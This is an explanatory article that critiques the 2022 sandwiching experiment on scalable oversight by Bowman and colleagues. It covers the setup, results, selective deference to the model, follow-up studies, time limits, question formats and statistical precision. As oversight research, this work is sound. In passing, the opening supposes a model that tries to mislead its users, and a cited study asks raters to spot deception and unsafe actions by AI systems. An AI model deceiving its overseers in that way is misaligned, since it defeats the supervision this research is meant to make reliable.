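# Critiques and limits of the 2022 sandwiching experiment by Bowman and colleagues

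## What did the 2022 experiment do, and what did its authors claim?

Sandwiching is a way of testing methods for supervising AI systems. Researchers choose a task on which a model is more capable than the non-experts who use it but less capable than the experts who check the outcome. They then see how much reliable work the non-experts can get out of the model without the experts' help. The idea dates from 2021, and Bowman, Hyun and colleagues first tested it in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022). They reported that people chatting with an unreliable language model answered hard questions better than either did alone. Most of the team worked at Anthropic, the AI company that built the model, and they presented the result as a proof of concept. How much more the result supports depends on how the participants used the model, the details of the tasks,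 and whether anything similar would happen with a model that tried to mislead its users or knew more than any expert.

### Scalable oversight and the sandwich

Developers steer language models largely through human judgments. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method by 2022, people compare a model's outputs, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they prefer. This works only while people can tell which output is better. Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems in ways that still work when the systems are more capable than their supervisors.

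The term "scalable oversight" used to have a narrower meaning. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) applied it to objectives that take too many resources to evaluate often during training, with a cleaning robot as the example. A supervisor in that case can judge the work, but not often enough, whereas the supervisors Bowman and colleagues had in mind may be unable to judge it at all. The problem is still open. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists scalable oversight as a research area and warns that its main techniques might not scale to superhuman systems. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes progress in limited scenarios but no documented case of a frontier lab using such protocols in production.

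In 2022, no model broadly outperformed people, which was an obstacle to experiments. The year before, Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, had proposed a workaround with three roles: an existing model, people it already outperforms at some task, and a more capable group kept in reserve to check the result.

- The non-experts understand the task and want it done well, but they lack some skill or knowledge that it requires. Without help they can neither do it reliably nor tell whether the model has done it.
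- The model has most of the skill or knowledge required, but does not reliably apply it when someone simply asks.
- The experts can judge the work, and they take no part until the end. The non-experts may not consult them or use anything they have already written.

The non-experts stand in for humanity in a future where AI systems know more than anyone. The experts provide a trustworthy check on whether the supervision worked, which humanity would lack in that future.

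Cotra's example was medical advice from GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. OpenAI had trained it on far more medical research than any one clinician has read, along with a great deal of outdated research and uninformed social media posts about illness. The question was whether a group of people with no medical training could get it to give only sound advice, without consulting clinicians or the medical literature. Bowman and colleagues suggest that the group might start by prompting the model in many different ways and accepting only the answers that it gave consistently, with consistent and reasonable-sounding evidence. That might not be enough, because a model that had thoroughly learned a popular error would also pass this test. Clinicians would grade the advice afterwards to show whether the method had worked.

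Bowman and colleagues organize this kind of work as two nested loops. In the inner loop, non-experts repeatedly try to align the model, meaning to get it to apply its abilities to the task they have set, and stop when they are convinced they have succeeded. Experts then compare the result with a model aligned under their own careful supervision. In the outer loop, researchers revise the oversight method and rerun the inner loop until they can say whether any method of that type is good enough and, if none is, how often such methods fail and how harmful the failures are likely to be. The eventual goal is a method that lets non-experts succeed in the inner loop on the first attempt and know that they have, because nobody will be available to correct them when the model outperforms every expert.

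The design is still in use. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) restates the same roles and measures an oversight method by the gap between the alignment non-experts achieve and the alignment experts achieve. Its non-expert is a user who wants a piece of software and has to guide a model in writing its requirements.

### Two relaxations

The 2022 experiment simplified the sandwiching setup in two ways, which Bowman and colleagues call relaxations. They said that each narrows the conclusions one can draw.

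One restriction was that participants could talk to the model but could not retrain it or look inside it. In Cotra's proposal, the non-experts try to produce a model that does the task well by itself. The 2022 experiment instead graded the answers people gave while using the model. Bowman and colleagues argued that success under this restriction would be nearly as strong evidence as success in the full design, since developers could later train the model on the answers that such human–model teams produce.

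The experiment also used answer keys instead of experts. This made it much simpler to run, but it limits the method to tasks that already have answer keys, such as multiple-choice tests. It also doesn't show how well an expert could have made the same model perform, which is the standard the full design calls for.

With both relaxations in place, little remains of the two loops, since nobody trains a model and no expert reviews one. The experiment only compares people's accuracy with the model's help (assisted accuracy), their accuracy without it (unassisted accuracy) and the accuracy of the model alone.

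### The tasks, the people and the model

Both tasks came from existing benchmarks for language models. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced one of these, MMLU, which consists of four-option exam questions from 57 school, university and professional subjects, including law, medicine, mathematics and history. Many of the questions require specialist knowledge. Bowman and colleagues expected the model to have learned much of that knowledge in training but to be poor at putting it together, which would leave the person something to contribute. Hendrycks and colleagues had already given MMLU questions to crowdworkers, who scored 34.5%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Bowman and colleagues mistakenly believed that nobody had tested people on MMLU questions before.

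QuALITY is a benchmark of four-option reading questions about texts of roughly 5,000 words, mostly science fiction stories and magazine articles. To build it, Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) had question writers read each text in full and paid them bonuses for questions that people got wrong when they had only 45 seconds to search the text. About half of the final questions met that standard. Anyone who reads English well can answer most QuALITY questions given enough time, so Bowman and colleagues imposed a five-minute limit to make participants need help.

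The data-labelling company Surge AI recruited ten people, five for each task, and paid them at least $20 an hour. The published results include four of the five in each group, because one person on each task scored so well without the model that it could do little to improve their score. Every participant answered 100 questions with the model and then a different 100 without it or any other outside resource.

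The experiment used a 52-billion-parameter chat assistant that Anthropic had trained with human feedback to be helpful, rather than one of its versions trained to avoid harmful output. Participants saw a chat window beside the question, its four options and a five-point scale for their confidence. The model did not automatically receive the question, so participants had to decide what to ask, but it did receive the text for QuALITY. A reset button cleared the conversation from the model's memory but left it on the participant's screen. The assistant tended not to contradict itself, so starting over could expose a mistake. After participants answered each question, the interface showed the correct answer.

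Participants could otherwise use the model however they liked. In the instructions for QuALITY, the researchers told them that they would get less than three quarters right if they just asked the assistant to answer for them, and that the researchers wanted to see whether they could reach 80 or 90%. They suggested asking the assistant for quotations from the story, the best arguments for and against each option, or a critique of its earlier replies.

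In one MMLU conversation that the paper reproduces, the participant had to pick the legal name for a restriction in a farmer's land sale, where the deed limited later subdivision to lots of at least two acres. The participant first described the case without the options, and the model called the restriction a restrictive covenant, which was not among them. The participant reset the chat and asked what each of three options meant, then which of them would fit a limit on lot size. The model answered "negative covenant." The participant asked about the fourth option, reset the chat again, and gave the model the whole case with all four options. The model gave the same answer, and the participant chose it, correctly. Conversations on MMLU averaged 10.9 turns and two resets. Conversations on QuALITY, which was timed, averaged 6.3 turns and almost no resets.

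### Results

Bowman and colleagues scored the model alone in several ways, using the full validation sets (the parts of the benchmarks set aside for development), not just the participants' 100 questions. The simplest method was to show it a question and take the option letter it rated most probable. The most successful was to have it write 20 separate chains of reasoning, keep the one that a second model trained on human preferences scored highest, and answer based on that one. For MMLU, this prompt also included five sample questions with their correct answers.

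Bowman and colleagues also combined the four participants' answers in a vote weighted by confidence. They treated each person's stated confidence as the probability of the chosen option and split the remainder evenly among the other three. They then multiplied these probabilities across people and selected the option with the highest product, so someone who was only guessing had no influence.

| Accuracy (%) | MMLU | QuALITY, five-minute limit |
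|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| People alone, majority vote | 66.0 | 50.0 |
| Model alone | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| Model alone, best prompting | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| People with model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| People with model, majority vote | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0 | 93.5 |

Individuals using the model beat the model's best score by about 10 points on both tasks. They beat individuals without it by 18 points on MMLU and 28 on QuALITY. The largest reported gain, 36 points, is the difference between the majority votes of people with and without the model on QuALITY. The same comparison gives only 12 points on MMLU, because the majority vote of four unassisted people already matched the model's best score.

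The expert figures are rougher than the other figures in the table. For MMLU, Hendrycks and colleagues used the score of test-takers at the 95th percentile where an exam published one and made an educated guess where it did not. The QuALITY "experts" are ordinary readers without a time limit. Pang and colleagues had three of them answer each of 367 questions and scored their majority vote, so their 93.5% is more naturally compared with the assisted vote of 86.0% than with the individual score of 76.8%.

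Sandwiching also tests whether non-experts can tell when they have succeeded, and the results there were weaker. Access to the model raised participants' average confidence from 54% to 80% on MMLU and from 38% to 75% on QuALITY. Those averages are close to assisted accuracy, but participants were overconfident in the answers they were surest of. When the vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right 81% of the time on MMLU and 88% on QuALITY.

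### Three claims

Readers might base three easily confused claims on these numbers. Bowman and colleagues made two of them and explicitly declined to make the third.

Bowman and colleagues claimed that the two tasks were suitable for sandwiching. They required that careful people do poorly on a task alone and improve substantially by interacting with the model, and both tasks met these conditions. In their conclusion, they treat this as the more important finding because it means that researchers can test oversight methods on existing datasets. MMLU is less suitable than QuALITY, though. In its general form, sandwiching requires a model that is more capable than the non-experts, but on MMLU the model and the average participant both scored 57.2%. The model scored higher only when its prompts included correct answers to sample questions, and Bowman and colleagues acknowledge that this kind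 of expert help makes those scores somewhat artificially strong.

Bowman and colleagues also claimed that chatting with the model helps people with hard questions, and the table directly supports this for these participants and tasks. It is less clear how the model helped. The researchers took the assisted participants' lead over the model as preliminary evidence that the model was somewhat misaligned, in the sense that it had abilities that simple prompting failed to bring out. But assisted accuracy would also rise if participants gave their own answer when they knew it and the model's answer otherwise, which would require no skill at supervising the model.

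Bowman and colleagues wrote that their results do not justify concluding that chat would be a satisfactory way to oversee more capable future systems, and they listed six limitations as reasons. Their abstract calls chat "a trivial baseline strategy", and they picked it as an obvious starting point, not as the approach they expected to work best in the end. They hoped later trials would use more elaborate methods, such as debate, in which a model argues both sides of a question before a human judge, and recursive reward modeling, in which people supervise a model with the help of an AI critic that they have trained in the same way.

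## Did participants simply defer to the model when they were unsure?

Participants may well have deferred to the model on MMLU when they were unsure. Someone who uses their own answer when they know it and the model's answer otherwise can beat the model without ever catching a mistake by questioning it. This habit would produce almost exactly the MMLU score that Bowman and colleagues reported. It explains the QuALITY score less well, and on that task participants could check the model's claims against the text. Deference matters because supervisors don't need an oversight method for questions they can already answer, and they do no better than the model on questions where they simply accept its answer.

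### Full and selective deference

Participants who always gave the model's answer would have matched the model's accuracy, which with the simplest prompting was 57.2% on MMLU and 59.2% on QuALITY. Participants beat even the model's best-prompted scores by about 10 points, so they can't have always deferred.

Selective deference means giving the model's answer only when one doesn't know the answer oneself. It scores higher than either the person or the model alone whenever each knows some answers that the other gets wrong. The following estimate of how much it would have gained in 2022 is this reference's own and does not come from the literature.

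Suppose a person knows a share k of the answers and guesses among four options on the rest. Their unassisted accuracy is then k + (1 − k)/4, so k is their unassisted accuracy minus 0.25, divided by 0.75. For MMLU this gives (0.572 − 0.25)/0.75 = 0.43. Now suppose the model has accuracy m, and is no more or less likely to be right on questions the person knows. The pair gets all of the known questions right, plus a share m of the others:

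k + (1 − k)m = m + k(1 − m)

The gain over the model, k(1 − m), is the share of questions that the person knows and the model gets wrong.

| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Share of answers people know (k) | 43% | 31% |
| Selective deference, model's simplest prompting | 75.6% | 72.0% |
| Selective deference, model's best prompting | 80.4% | 77.3% |
| Observed accuracy with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |

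The MMLU match is partly luck. Each condition had only 100 questions, so chance could move the human scores by several points and could explain the 4.8-point shortfall on QuALITY. It's also unclear which model accuracy to compare these scores with. Participants could ask the model to reason step by step, which was part of the best prompting method, so they may have been deferring to more accurate answers than the simplest prompt produces. But getting better answers from the model is a skill, and if the QuALITY score depended on that skill, participants weren't simply deferring.

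The calculation also assumes that people can tell which answers they know. If they were sure of a wrong answer on one MMLU question in ten, the same unassisted score would imply k = 0.46, and selective deference would give 71.3%. People may also have partial knowledge, such as being able to rule out two options, and the calculation wrongly treats this as full knowledge of fewer answers.

The assumption that people's knowledge is independent of the model's matters more. Without it, the pair's accuracy is m + k(1 − a), where m is the model's overall accuracy, k is the share of questions the person knows, and a is the model's accuracy on those questions. People and models probably find many of the same questions easy, which would make a higher than m. If a were 80%, selective deference on MMLU would give only 65.8%, and if the model answered correctly every question the person knew, there would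 be no gain. If people instead tended to know the answers the model gets wrong, so that a was 40%, the pair would reach 83.0%.

On QuALITY, the 31% is probably too high for people using the model, because it comes from people who could spend all five minutes on the text. Those with the model had to fit the conversation into the same five minutes. If so, selective deference explains less of the QuALITY gain than the 31% would suggest.

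### Shorter conversations, better answers

Selective deference could have produced the MMLU result. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of it in the original data and in an unpublished replication that Bowman and colleagues shared with them. They reasoned that if participants did better because they cross-examined the model, longer conversations should not be associated with worse answers.

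On MMLU, participants did defer to the model when they were unsure. They sent the model an average of 4.52 messages on questions they got right and 5.60 on questions they got wrong. The gap was larger in the replication (3.61 and 5.80). Each extra message was associated with 7% lower odds of a correct answer in the original data and 15% lower odds in the replication. In both datasets, participants were also less likely to be right if they had reset the conversation, the step that cross-examination depends on.

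Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants may have deferred mainly when they were uncertain. If so, short conversations would include many questions where the participant already knew the answer and hardly needed the model.

This evidence is weaker than it might look. Hard questions are likely to cause both long conversations and wrong answers, so the same pattern could appear even if every extra message helped. A careful participant who stopped early when the model's replies were consistent, and kept probing when they weren't, would also have their longest conversations on the questions where the model was least reliable.

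Hard questions can also shorten conversations. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) reports a much larger study of people answering MMLU questions with a chatbot. In its pilots, college mathematics was too hard for most people, who tended to take the model's first answer without much interaction. The number of messages therefore doesn't reliably show whether someone was deferring.

The 2022 data don't show what each participant would have answered alone on the same question, which would be better evidence of whether they deferred. Participants answered one set of 100 questions with the model and a different set without it, so when someone sent one message and answered correctly, it is unclear whether they already knew the answer or took it from the model.

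On QuALITY, conversation length was not linked to accuracy. Conversations averaged 4.53 messages for right answers and 4.54 for wrong ones, and the small difference in the replication was not statistically significant. Recchia and colleagues accept that selective deference on factual questions does not explain the QuALITY gain. They suggest that people may have contributed a different kind of complementary skill.

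### What participants said they did

Participants described questioning the model actively rather than simply deferring to it. In the notes that Bowman and colleagues collected, people working on MMLU reported asking for specific facts and definitions before asking about the whole question, so that a false answer from the model would not sway them. They also asked about each option as a separate true-or-false question, resetting the conversation each time, to expose uncertainty or inconsistency. They learned to trust the model's facts more than its arithmetic or long chains of reasoning. This selective trust depended on knowing the model's weaknesses, and participants could apply it without already knowing the answer.

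On QuALITY, participants asked the model for quotations and searched the story to confirm them. When the model only paraphrased, they searched for distinctive words it had used. One of the randomly chosen conversations in the paper shows why checking was useful. One answer option said that a Martian had mugged Dennis, a space patrol captain, and the participant asked whether Dennis was ever mugged. The model answered yes, but then described him chasing a space pirate and winning a battle, with no mention of a mugging. Even someone who hadn't read the story could see from the full reply that it didn't support the "yes".

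The MMLU conversations are harder to interpret. The paper reproduces two random ones, and in both the participant settled on the model's answer. In one, about why the sociologist Max Weber called all knowledge "value-relevant", the participant asked the question three ways with resets in between, got consistent replies, and accepted the answer. The participant did check the model, but deferring would have led to the same answer. Showing that cross-examination raised accuracy would require cases where it led people to reject a wrong answer, and Bowman and colleagues did not count these. Some of the strategies also came from the instructions, so the notes partly reflect what participants had been told to try.

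Participants' confidence ratings suggest that they trusted the model too much, at least on MMLU. Bowman and colleagues measured calibration error by grouping answers by stated confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group. For individuals on MMLU, this error rose from 6 points without the model to 12 with it, while on QuALITY it fell from 17 to 7. The results may differ because people could check the model's claims against the story on QuALITY, whereas on MMLU they could check them only against their own knowledge and the model's other replies. Bowman and colleagues saw participants accept false claims that the model had made sound confident and plausible.

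The combined answers on MMLU were even less well calibrated. Of the 100 answers, 84 reached the maximum confidence, but only 81% of those were right. This may be partly because the vote treats people's judgments as independent, even though all four people had consulted the same model and could have picked up the same errors.

### Two experiments with less prior knowledge

Recchia and colleagues also ran two new experiments, using questions where they expected people to know little that the model didn't. If the 2022 gain came from selective deference, it should mostly disappear on these questions.

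In Study 1, 192 people each answered four two-option questions, one on contract law, one on evidence law, one on medicine and one on the grammar of Lojban, a constructed language. For each question, they answered alone, chatted with a 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and then gave a final answer. The instructions described the strategies that participants had found useful in 2022, including cross-examination with resets. The researchers chose the questions so that the model, when asked directly, initially got exactly three of each person's four right.

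Participants scored about 55% alone and 71% after the chat, significantly below the model's 75%. With two options per question, 55% alone implies that they knew about 10% of the answers. If they had deferred to the model on the rest, they would have scored 77.5% by the formula above. So participants had little knowledge to add and also overruled the model when they shouldn't have.

Still, there were 72 conversations after which people answered correctly even though the model's initial answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues read them all:

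- In 40, participants drew out contradictions, pieced together information from different lines of questioning, or both.
- In 20, the model supported the correct answer during the chat, presumably because of different wording or randomness in its replies.
- In 6, participants learned nothing useful.
- In 4, they seem to have entered the opposite of what they meant.
- One participant already knew the answer, and another broke the rules by consulting an outside source.

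I think the first group is the best evidence in either paper that questioning a model can expose its errors to people who don't already know the answer. But the model was initially wrong on 192 questions, and even counting all 72, people got only 38% of those right. They also abandoned roughly 100 of the model's correct answers, which more than cancelled the gain.

Half of the participants read the model's arguments for both answers before chatting with it. The difference in overall accuracy between them and the other participants was not statistically significant, but they were more accurate when the model's initial answer was wrong. This finding was exploratory because the researchers had not planned the test in advance.

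Study 2 gave people more time and outside sources. Each of 106 freelancers answered 48 two-option questions in similar subjects. They recorded their confidence, read an answer and explanation from a 2023 version of GPT-4 that was right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes per question researching online. Half also received a model-written list of questions to guide their research. The group without the list scored 74% and the group with it 73%.

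Research made participants more confident in the model's answer on average, even when that answer was wrong. This happened even among those offered $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute it to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour information that supports what people already believe. Participants knew that the model was usually right, and may have become surer of its conclusion whenever they confirmed one of its claims. However, their confidence rose less when the model was wrong than when it was right, so the research did help them somewhat to tell right answers from wrong ones.

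Ten other people did the same research without any AI answer and scored 73%. If this means they settled 46% of the questions and guessed the rest, then someone who settled as many while seeing the model's answer, and deferred to it only on the rest, should score about 86%. The actual participants scored 12 or 13 points lower. Confirmation bias would explain this gap, but so would web research that led people to the same errors as the model or left them confidently wrong. Ten people recruited outside the randomized comparison aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

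Neither study is a direct replication of the 2022 experiment. Both used two-option questions, different subjects and more accurate models, and neither showed participants the correct answer after each question. People in Study 1 had four questions to get used to the model, compared with 100 in 2022. Study 2 replaced the conversation with a fixed written answer and allowed web searches. The results fit the view that the 2022 gain depended on prior knowledge, but they could also have come from inexperience with the model or from a model that was harder to outperform.

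### Other studies of people working with AI

The 2022 gain was unusual for its time. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23. The combination beat both by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better.

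Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. In one experiment they cite, people classified bird images with 81% accuracy, the AI with 73%, and the two together with 90%. In the same design with fake hotel reviews, people alone managed only 55%, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. The QuALITY result goes against this pattern, since the model was about 11 points better than people alone and the pair still did better than the model. Both findings can hold because results vary widely around the average, and Recchia and colleagues note that the average loss from combining people with AI disappears when only studies from 2022–23 are counted. Later exceptions include *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), a study of court rulings against parties who fail to respond. The AI outperformed unassisted reviewers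 on every requirement they checked, and reviewers using it generally did better still.

The study by Chang and colleagues is closer to the 2022 setup and includes the comparison that Bowman and colleagues lacked. In one condition, people answered each MMLU question alone and then again with a chatbot. They corrected 54% of their wrong answers and abandoned only 10% of their right ones. Selective deference would produce roughly this pattern, since people would keep the answers they knew and give up only some lucky guesses. But the way people asked also made a difference. On questions that the model almost never got right by itself, it gave the correct answer in nearly half of the conversations that ended in a correct answer.

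People using a model didn't reliably score higher than the model alone. With GPT-4o, a strong model at the time of the study, they scored lower on 57% of questions and higher on 15%. With the much weaker Llama-3.1-8b, they scored lower on 39% and higher on 44%.

The most direct way to look for overreliance is to separate the questions a model gets right from those it gets wrong, as more recent experiments do. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) showed people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers, with explanations, on questions where the model was unsure. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's 37.7%. It improved by 17.4 points where the model was right and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points where it was wrong, so people gained mainly by adopting correct suggestions.

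In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected judgments from 416 people on tasks such as spotting deception and unsafe actions by AI systems. On questions that the model got wrong, raters who saw three candidate answers from it were right 20.6% of the time, compared with 36.7% for raters without help. Some of this drop would occur even if raters deferred only when they were unsure, because they would no longer make lucky guesses. The rest would come from raters failing to use knowledge they had.

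The form of help seems to affect how much people defer. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people relied too much on an AI fact-checking assistant when they saw its verdict, explanation and confidence. They trusted it more appropriately when they saw only the search results and evidence it had found. This fits the contrast in the 2022 data, where calibration improved on the task that let people ask for a quotation and look it up.

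## How much of the result depends on the time limit, the question format and the participants?

The time limit explains much of why people with the model's help did better on QuALITY than people working alone, but not why they did better than the model. The multiple-choice format is a more serious concern, because people giving open-ended medical answers with a model's help have done much worse than the model alone. The main comparisons still hold, but the revealed answers, the two excluded participants and the small samples make them less precise than they look.

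### The five-minute limit

Reading a QuALITY text takes 15 to 30 minutes. Bowman and colleagues gave participants five, while the model received the whole text. The gap in expertise therefore comes from the time limit, since the "experts" just had more time. One participant reached 89% alone within the limit. Another 20 minutes would not close the gap for someone supervising a system that understands things they don't.

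The time limit lowered unassisted accuracy, which inflated the 28-point gain from using the model. It probably also reduced assisted participants' lead over the model alone, because they were short of time too. Without a limit, they would have scored higher but would hardly have needed the model's help.

The length of the limit may not matter much, as long as it is too short to read the text. Bowman had already worked on two similar experiments. In the first, *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues gave readers 90 seconds with a QuALITY text. They called the limit "more artificial than we'd like", but found almost no difference between 60 and 120 seconds in pilots. The follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), used five minutes, based on how long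 people took in a pilot. Even five minutes may be little better than a quick search. When Pang and colleagues allowed 45 seconds, about half of the questions were answered correctly by a majority of readers, and the unassisted vote in the sandwiching experiment was also right on half.

The concern about time limits doesn't apply to MMLU, which had none. Participants who didn't know a specialist term, such as "negative covenant", couldn't learn it just by taking longer. But they weren't allowed to search the web, so here too a rule kept them from closing part of the gap in their knowledge.

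Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, created a gap on QuALITY without a clock. Their judges never saw the text. They chose between two answers after reading arguments from people or GPT-4, who had the text and could reveal short quotations that the interface marked as genuine. One round could reveal at most 1.8% of an average story. Judges could continue as long as they liked, but each extra round cost them points. If a judge finally gave the correct answer probability p after continuing t times, their score was

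log₂(p) − 0.05t

A judge who stopped immediately at 50% would score −1, and one who became certain of the right answer after four extra rounds would score −0.2. The penalty for extra rounds discouraged judges from continuing until they had seen most of the story.

Hiding the text also makes selective deference nearly impossible. The stories were fiction, and in 91% of debates the judge started between 45% and 55% confident in each answer. Judges therefore had almost no relevant knowledge of their own, yet they still did much better than chance. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that exclusive access to a text is a limited kind of expertise. Their results may not apply to larger gaps in knowledge, or to experts who are better than the judge at reasoning or persuasion.

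### Four options and one agreed answer

Multiple-choice questions let Bowman and colleagues grade answers without experts, but also made the task easier. Participants could rule out options, ask the model about each one separately, or give it the whole list. The options can also give away information. Pang and colleagues trained a model that reached 43.3% on QuALITY without seeing the texts, only about five points below the 2022 participants who had five minutes to search them. Bowman and colleagues add that multiple-choice questions are fairly common online, so the model had to some extent been trained for this task. They expect oversight to matter most on tasks that differ more from what a model was trained on.

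The question format also affects how well the model seems to do alone. Chang and colleagues tested GPT-4o on high-school mathematics questions from MMLU in two ways. It scored 49% when it saw five example questions and had to reply with only a letter, and 85% when it could write freely. People using it scored 70–73%, so they did better than the model only by the first measure. In the 2022 experiment, the model's lower scores also came from choosing a letter without reasoning, so the participants' 18-point lead over the simplest MMLU prompt is probably misleading. Their 10-point lead over the model when it reasoned first is more meaningful, though better prompting might have reduced it further.

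MMLU's answer key is imperfect too. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had 14 experts check 5,700 questions, 100 from each subject, and estimated that 6.49% of all MMLU questions contain errors. These errors include wrong keys, unclear questions and questions with several correct options. The error rate varied by subject, with errors in 57% of the virology questions checked and more than 10% of those on professional law, which assume US law without saying so.

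At that rate, six or seven of the 100 assisted questions would be faulty. Faulty questions mostly penalize people who reason correctly, so they are more likely to have lowered the participants' scores than raised them. They could have raised scores if the model had memorized the answer key, including its mistakes. Gema and colleagues saw possible signs of memorization in later models, which did at least as well on faulty questions as on sound ones in law and formal logic. But memorization would also have raised the model's own score, so it wouldn't explain why people beat the model.

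Some QuALITY answers are also debatable. Michael and colleagues used only hard questions on which all of Pang and colleagues' untimed readers had agreed, but their debaters still rated the official answer as completely arguable 10% of the time and more likely wrong than right 3% of the time. In such cases, judges had to guess what the question writer had in mind, which is a different skill from finding the truth.

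People have had more trouble using models on open-ended questions. In *Clinical Knowledge in LLMs Does Not Translate to Human Interactions*, a preprint later published in *Nature Medicine*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) tested 1,298 members of the public on ten medical scenarios. Participants had to identify conditions that might explain the symptoms and decide what kind of care to seek. The researchers randomly assigned them to use one of three language models or, in the control group, any other source they liked. The models alone identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases and the right kind of care in 56.3%. People using the same models identified relevant conditions in less than 34.5% of cases and the right kind of care in less than 44.2%, no better than the control group.

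Physicians had similar difficulties. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 physicians an hour to work through up to six cases. For each case, the physicians listed possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each one, and what they would do next. The median score was 76% for physicians who had used GPT-4 and 74% for the others, and the graders didn't know which physicians had used it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, but with a prompt the researchers had refined, while the physicians had to write their own. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, notes that the trial rules out a large benefit to physicians but not a modest one, and that it didn't test why they failed to match the model.

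People can still benefit from a model when answers are open-ended. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, a trial in which 92 physicians answered open-ended questions about managing patients, those with GPT-4 scored higher than those without. The two trials above are a stronger challenge to the other 2022 finding, that people with a model beat the model alone. But the models in those trials were far better at the task than the people using them, which was not true of MMLU in 2022. None of these studies asked the same questions in both formats, so they can't separate the effect of the format from the effect of a stronger model.

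### Revealing the correct answers

Bowman and colleagues showed participants the correct answers to help them notice which strategies worked and try a wider range of them. The researchers acknowledge that this removes a major difficulty of scalable oversight, since real overseers would have to decide without an answer key whether their method was reliable enough to use.

Bowman and colleagues found little sign that feedback raised assisted accuracy. Accuracy with the model rose by an average of 0.7% between the first and second halves of the questions, and three of the eight participants didn't improve. This is weak evidence against an effect, because the standard error of that difference (the typical size of a chance error) is at least 3 points. Participants may also have learned most from their first few questions, which would have raised their scores in both halves. In the 90-second experiment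 by Parrish and colleagues, where readers also saw the correct answers, accuracy rose by about 4 points between their first ten questions and their last ten.

Feedback may matter more for confidence than for accuracy. Participants on MMLU were overconfident even though they found out after every question whether they had been right. Overseers who never found out would probably be worse calibrated. Bowman and colleagues planned to replace the feedback with practice on a different task in future experiments. Michael and colleagues hid the text from judges but still gave them feedback, partly to help them improve their strategies, so this problem remained.

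### The participants

Bowman and colleagues excluded two people, one who had scored 84% on MMLU without the model and one who had scored 89% on QuALITY without it. They couldn't rule out cheating, but thought it more likely that the first was unusually good at trivia and the second at speed-reading. They acknowledge that excluding such people makes it harder to see when the model fails to help.

Including the two excluded participants would raise average unassisted accuracy to about 63% on MMLU and 57% on QuALITY, still well below the 75.4% and 76.8% that the other participants reached with the model. Bowman and colleagues don't report how the excluded pair did with the model, although everyone completed the assisted questions first. If the pair did equally well with and without it, the average gain from the model would fall from 18 to 15 points on MMLU and from 28 to 23 on QuALITY. Assisted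 participants would lose their lead over the best-prompted model only if the pair had scored about 26% on MMLU and 27% on QuALITY with the model's help, which is close to guessing.

Each of the excluded participants did better alone than the combined vote of four people using the model (78% and 86%). For these tasks, finding a more capable person would have worked better than the oversight method, but that would not be possible once a model outperforms everyone.

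The remaining MMLU participants also knew more than most people. They scored 57.2% alone, compared with 34.5% for the crowdworkers whom Hendrycks and colleagues tested, though some of that difference may be due to effort. A score of 34.5% implies knowing about 13% of the answers, while 57.2% implies knowing about 43%. For people who know 13%, selective deference to the model with the simplest prompting would give 62.6%, below the 65.6% that the model scored with the best prompting. So if the 2022 participants mainly used selective deference, a less knowledgeable group might not have beaten the model.

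Participants earned no bonus for correct answers, but this probably made little difference. In pilots by Chang and colleagues, a bonus of $0.10 per correct answer was associated with scores about 3 points higher across people working alone and people working with a model.

The order of the conditions could have biased the result in either direction. Participants answered all the assisted questions before the unassisted ones. Bowman and colleagues argue that any learning would therefore have raised the unassisted scores and made the gain from assistance look smaller. But boredom or fatigue would have lowered the unassisted scores and exaggerated the gain. Parrish and colleagues avoided this problem in their 90-second experiment by having people switch between conditions in a random, balanced order.

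### How precise are the scores?

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological capabilities, warns that small samples often make human baselines noisy. In 2022, four people answered the same 100 assisted questions on each task. If their 400 answers were all independent, the standard error of the assisted MMLU score would be

√(0.754 × 0.246 / 400) = 2.2 points

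If the four people always got the same questions right and wrong, there would be only 100 independent results, and the standard error would be 4.3 points. The true standard error is probably between that and the figure for fully independent answers. Accounting for shared questions can matter even more when researchers test a model on them repeatedly. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for comparing language models, notes that doing so can more than triple the standard error.

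The 9.8-point lead of participants using the model over the best-prompted model alone on MMLU is between 2.3 and 4.6 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be luck. All eight participants also scored above 71% with the model, higher than its best score on either task. Bowman and colleagues could have made the comparison more precise by scoring the model on the same 100 questions as the participants, since these may have been easier than the rest of the benchmark.

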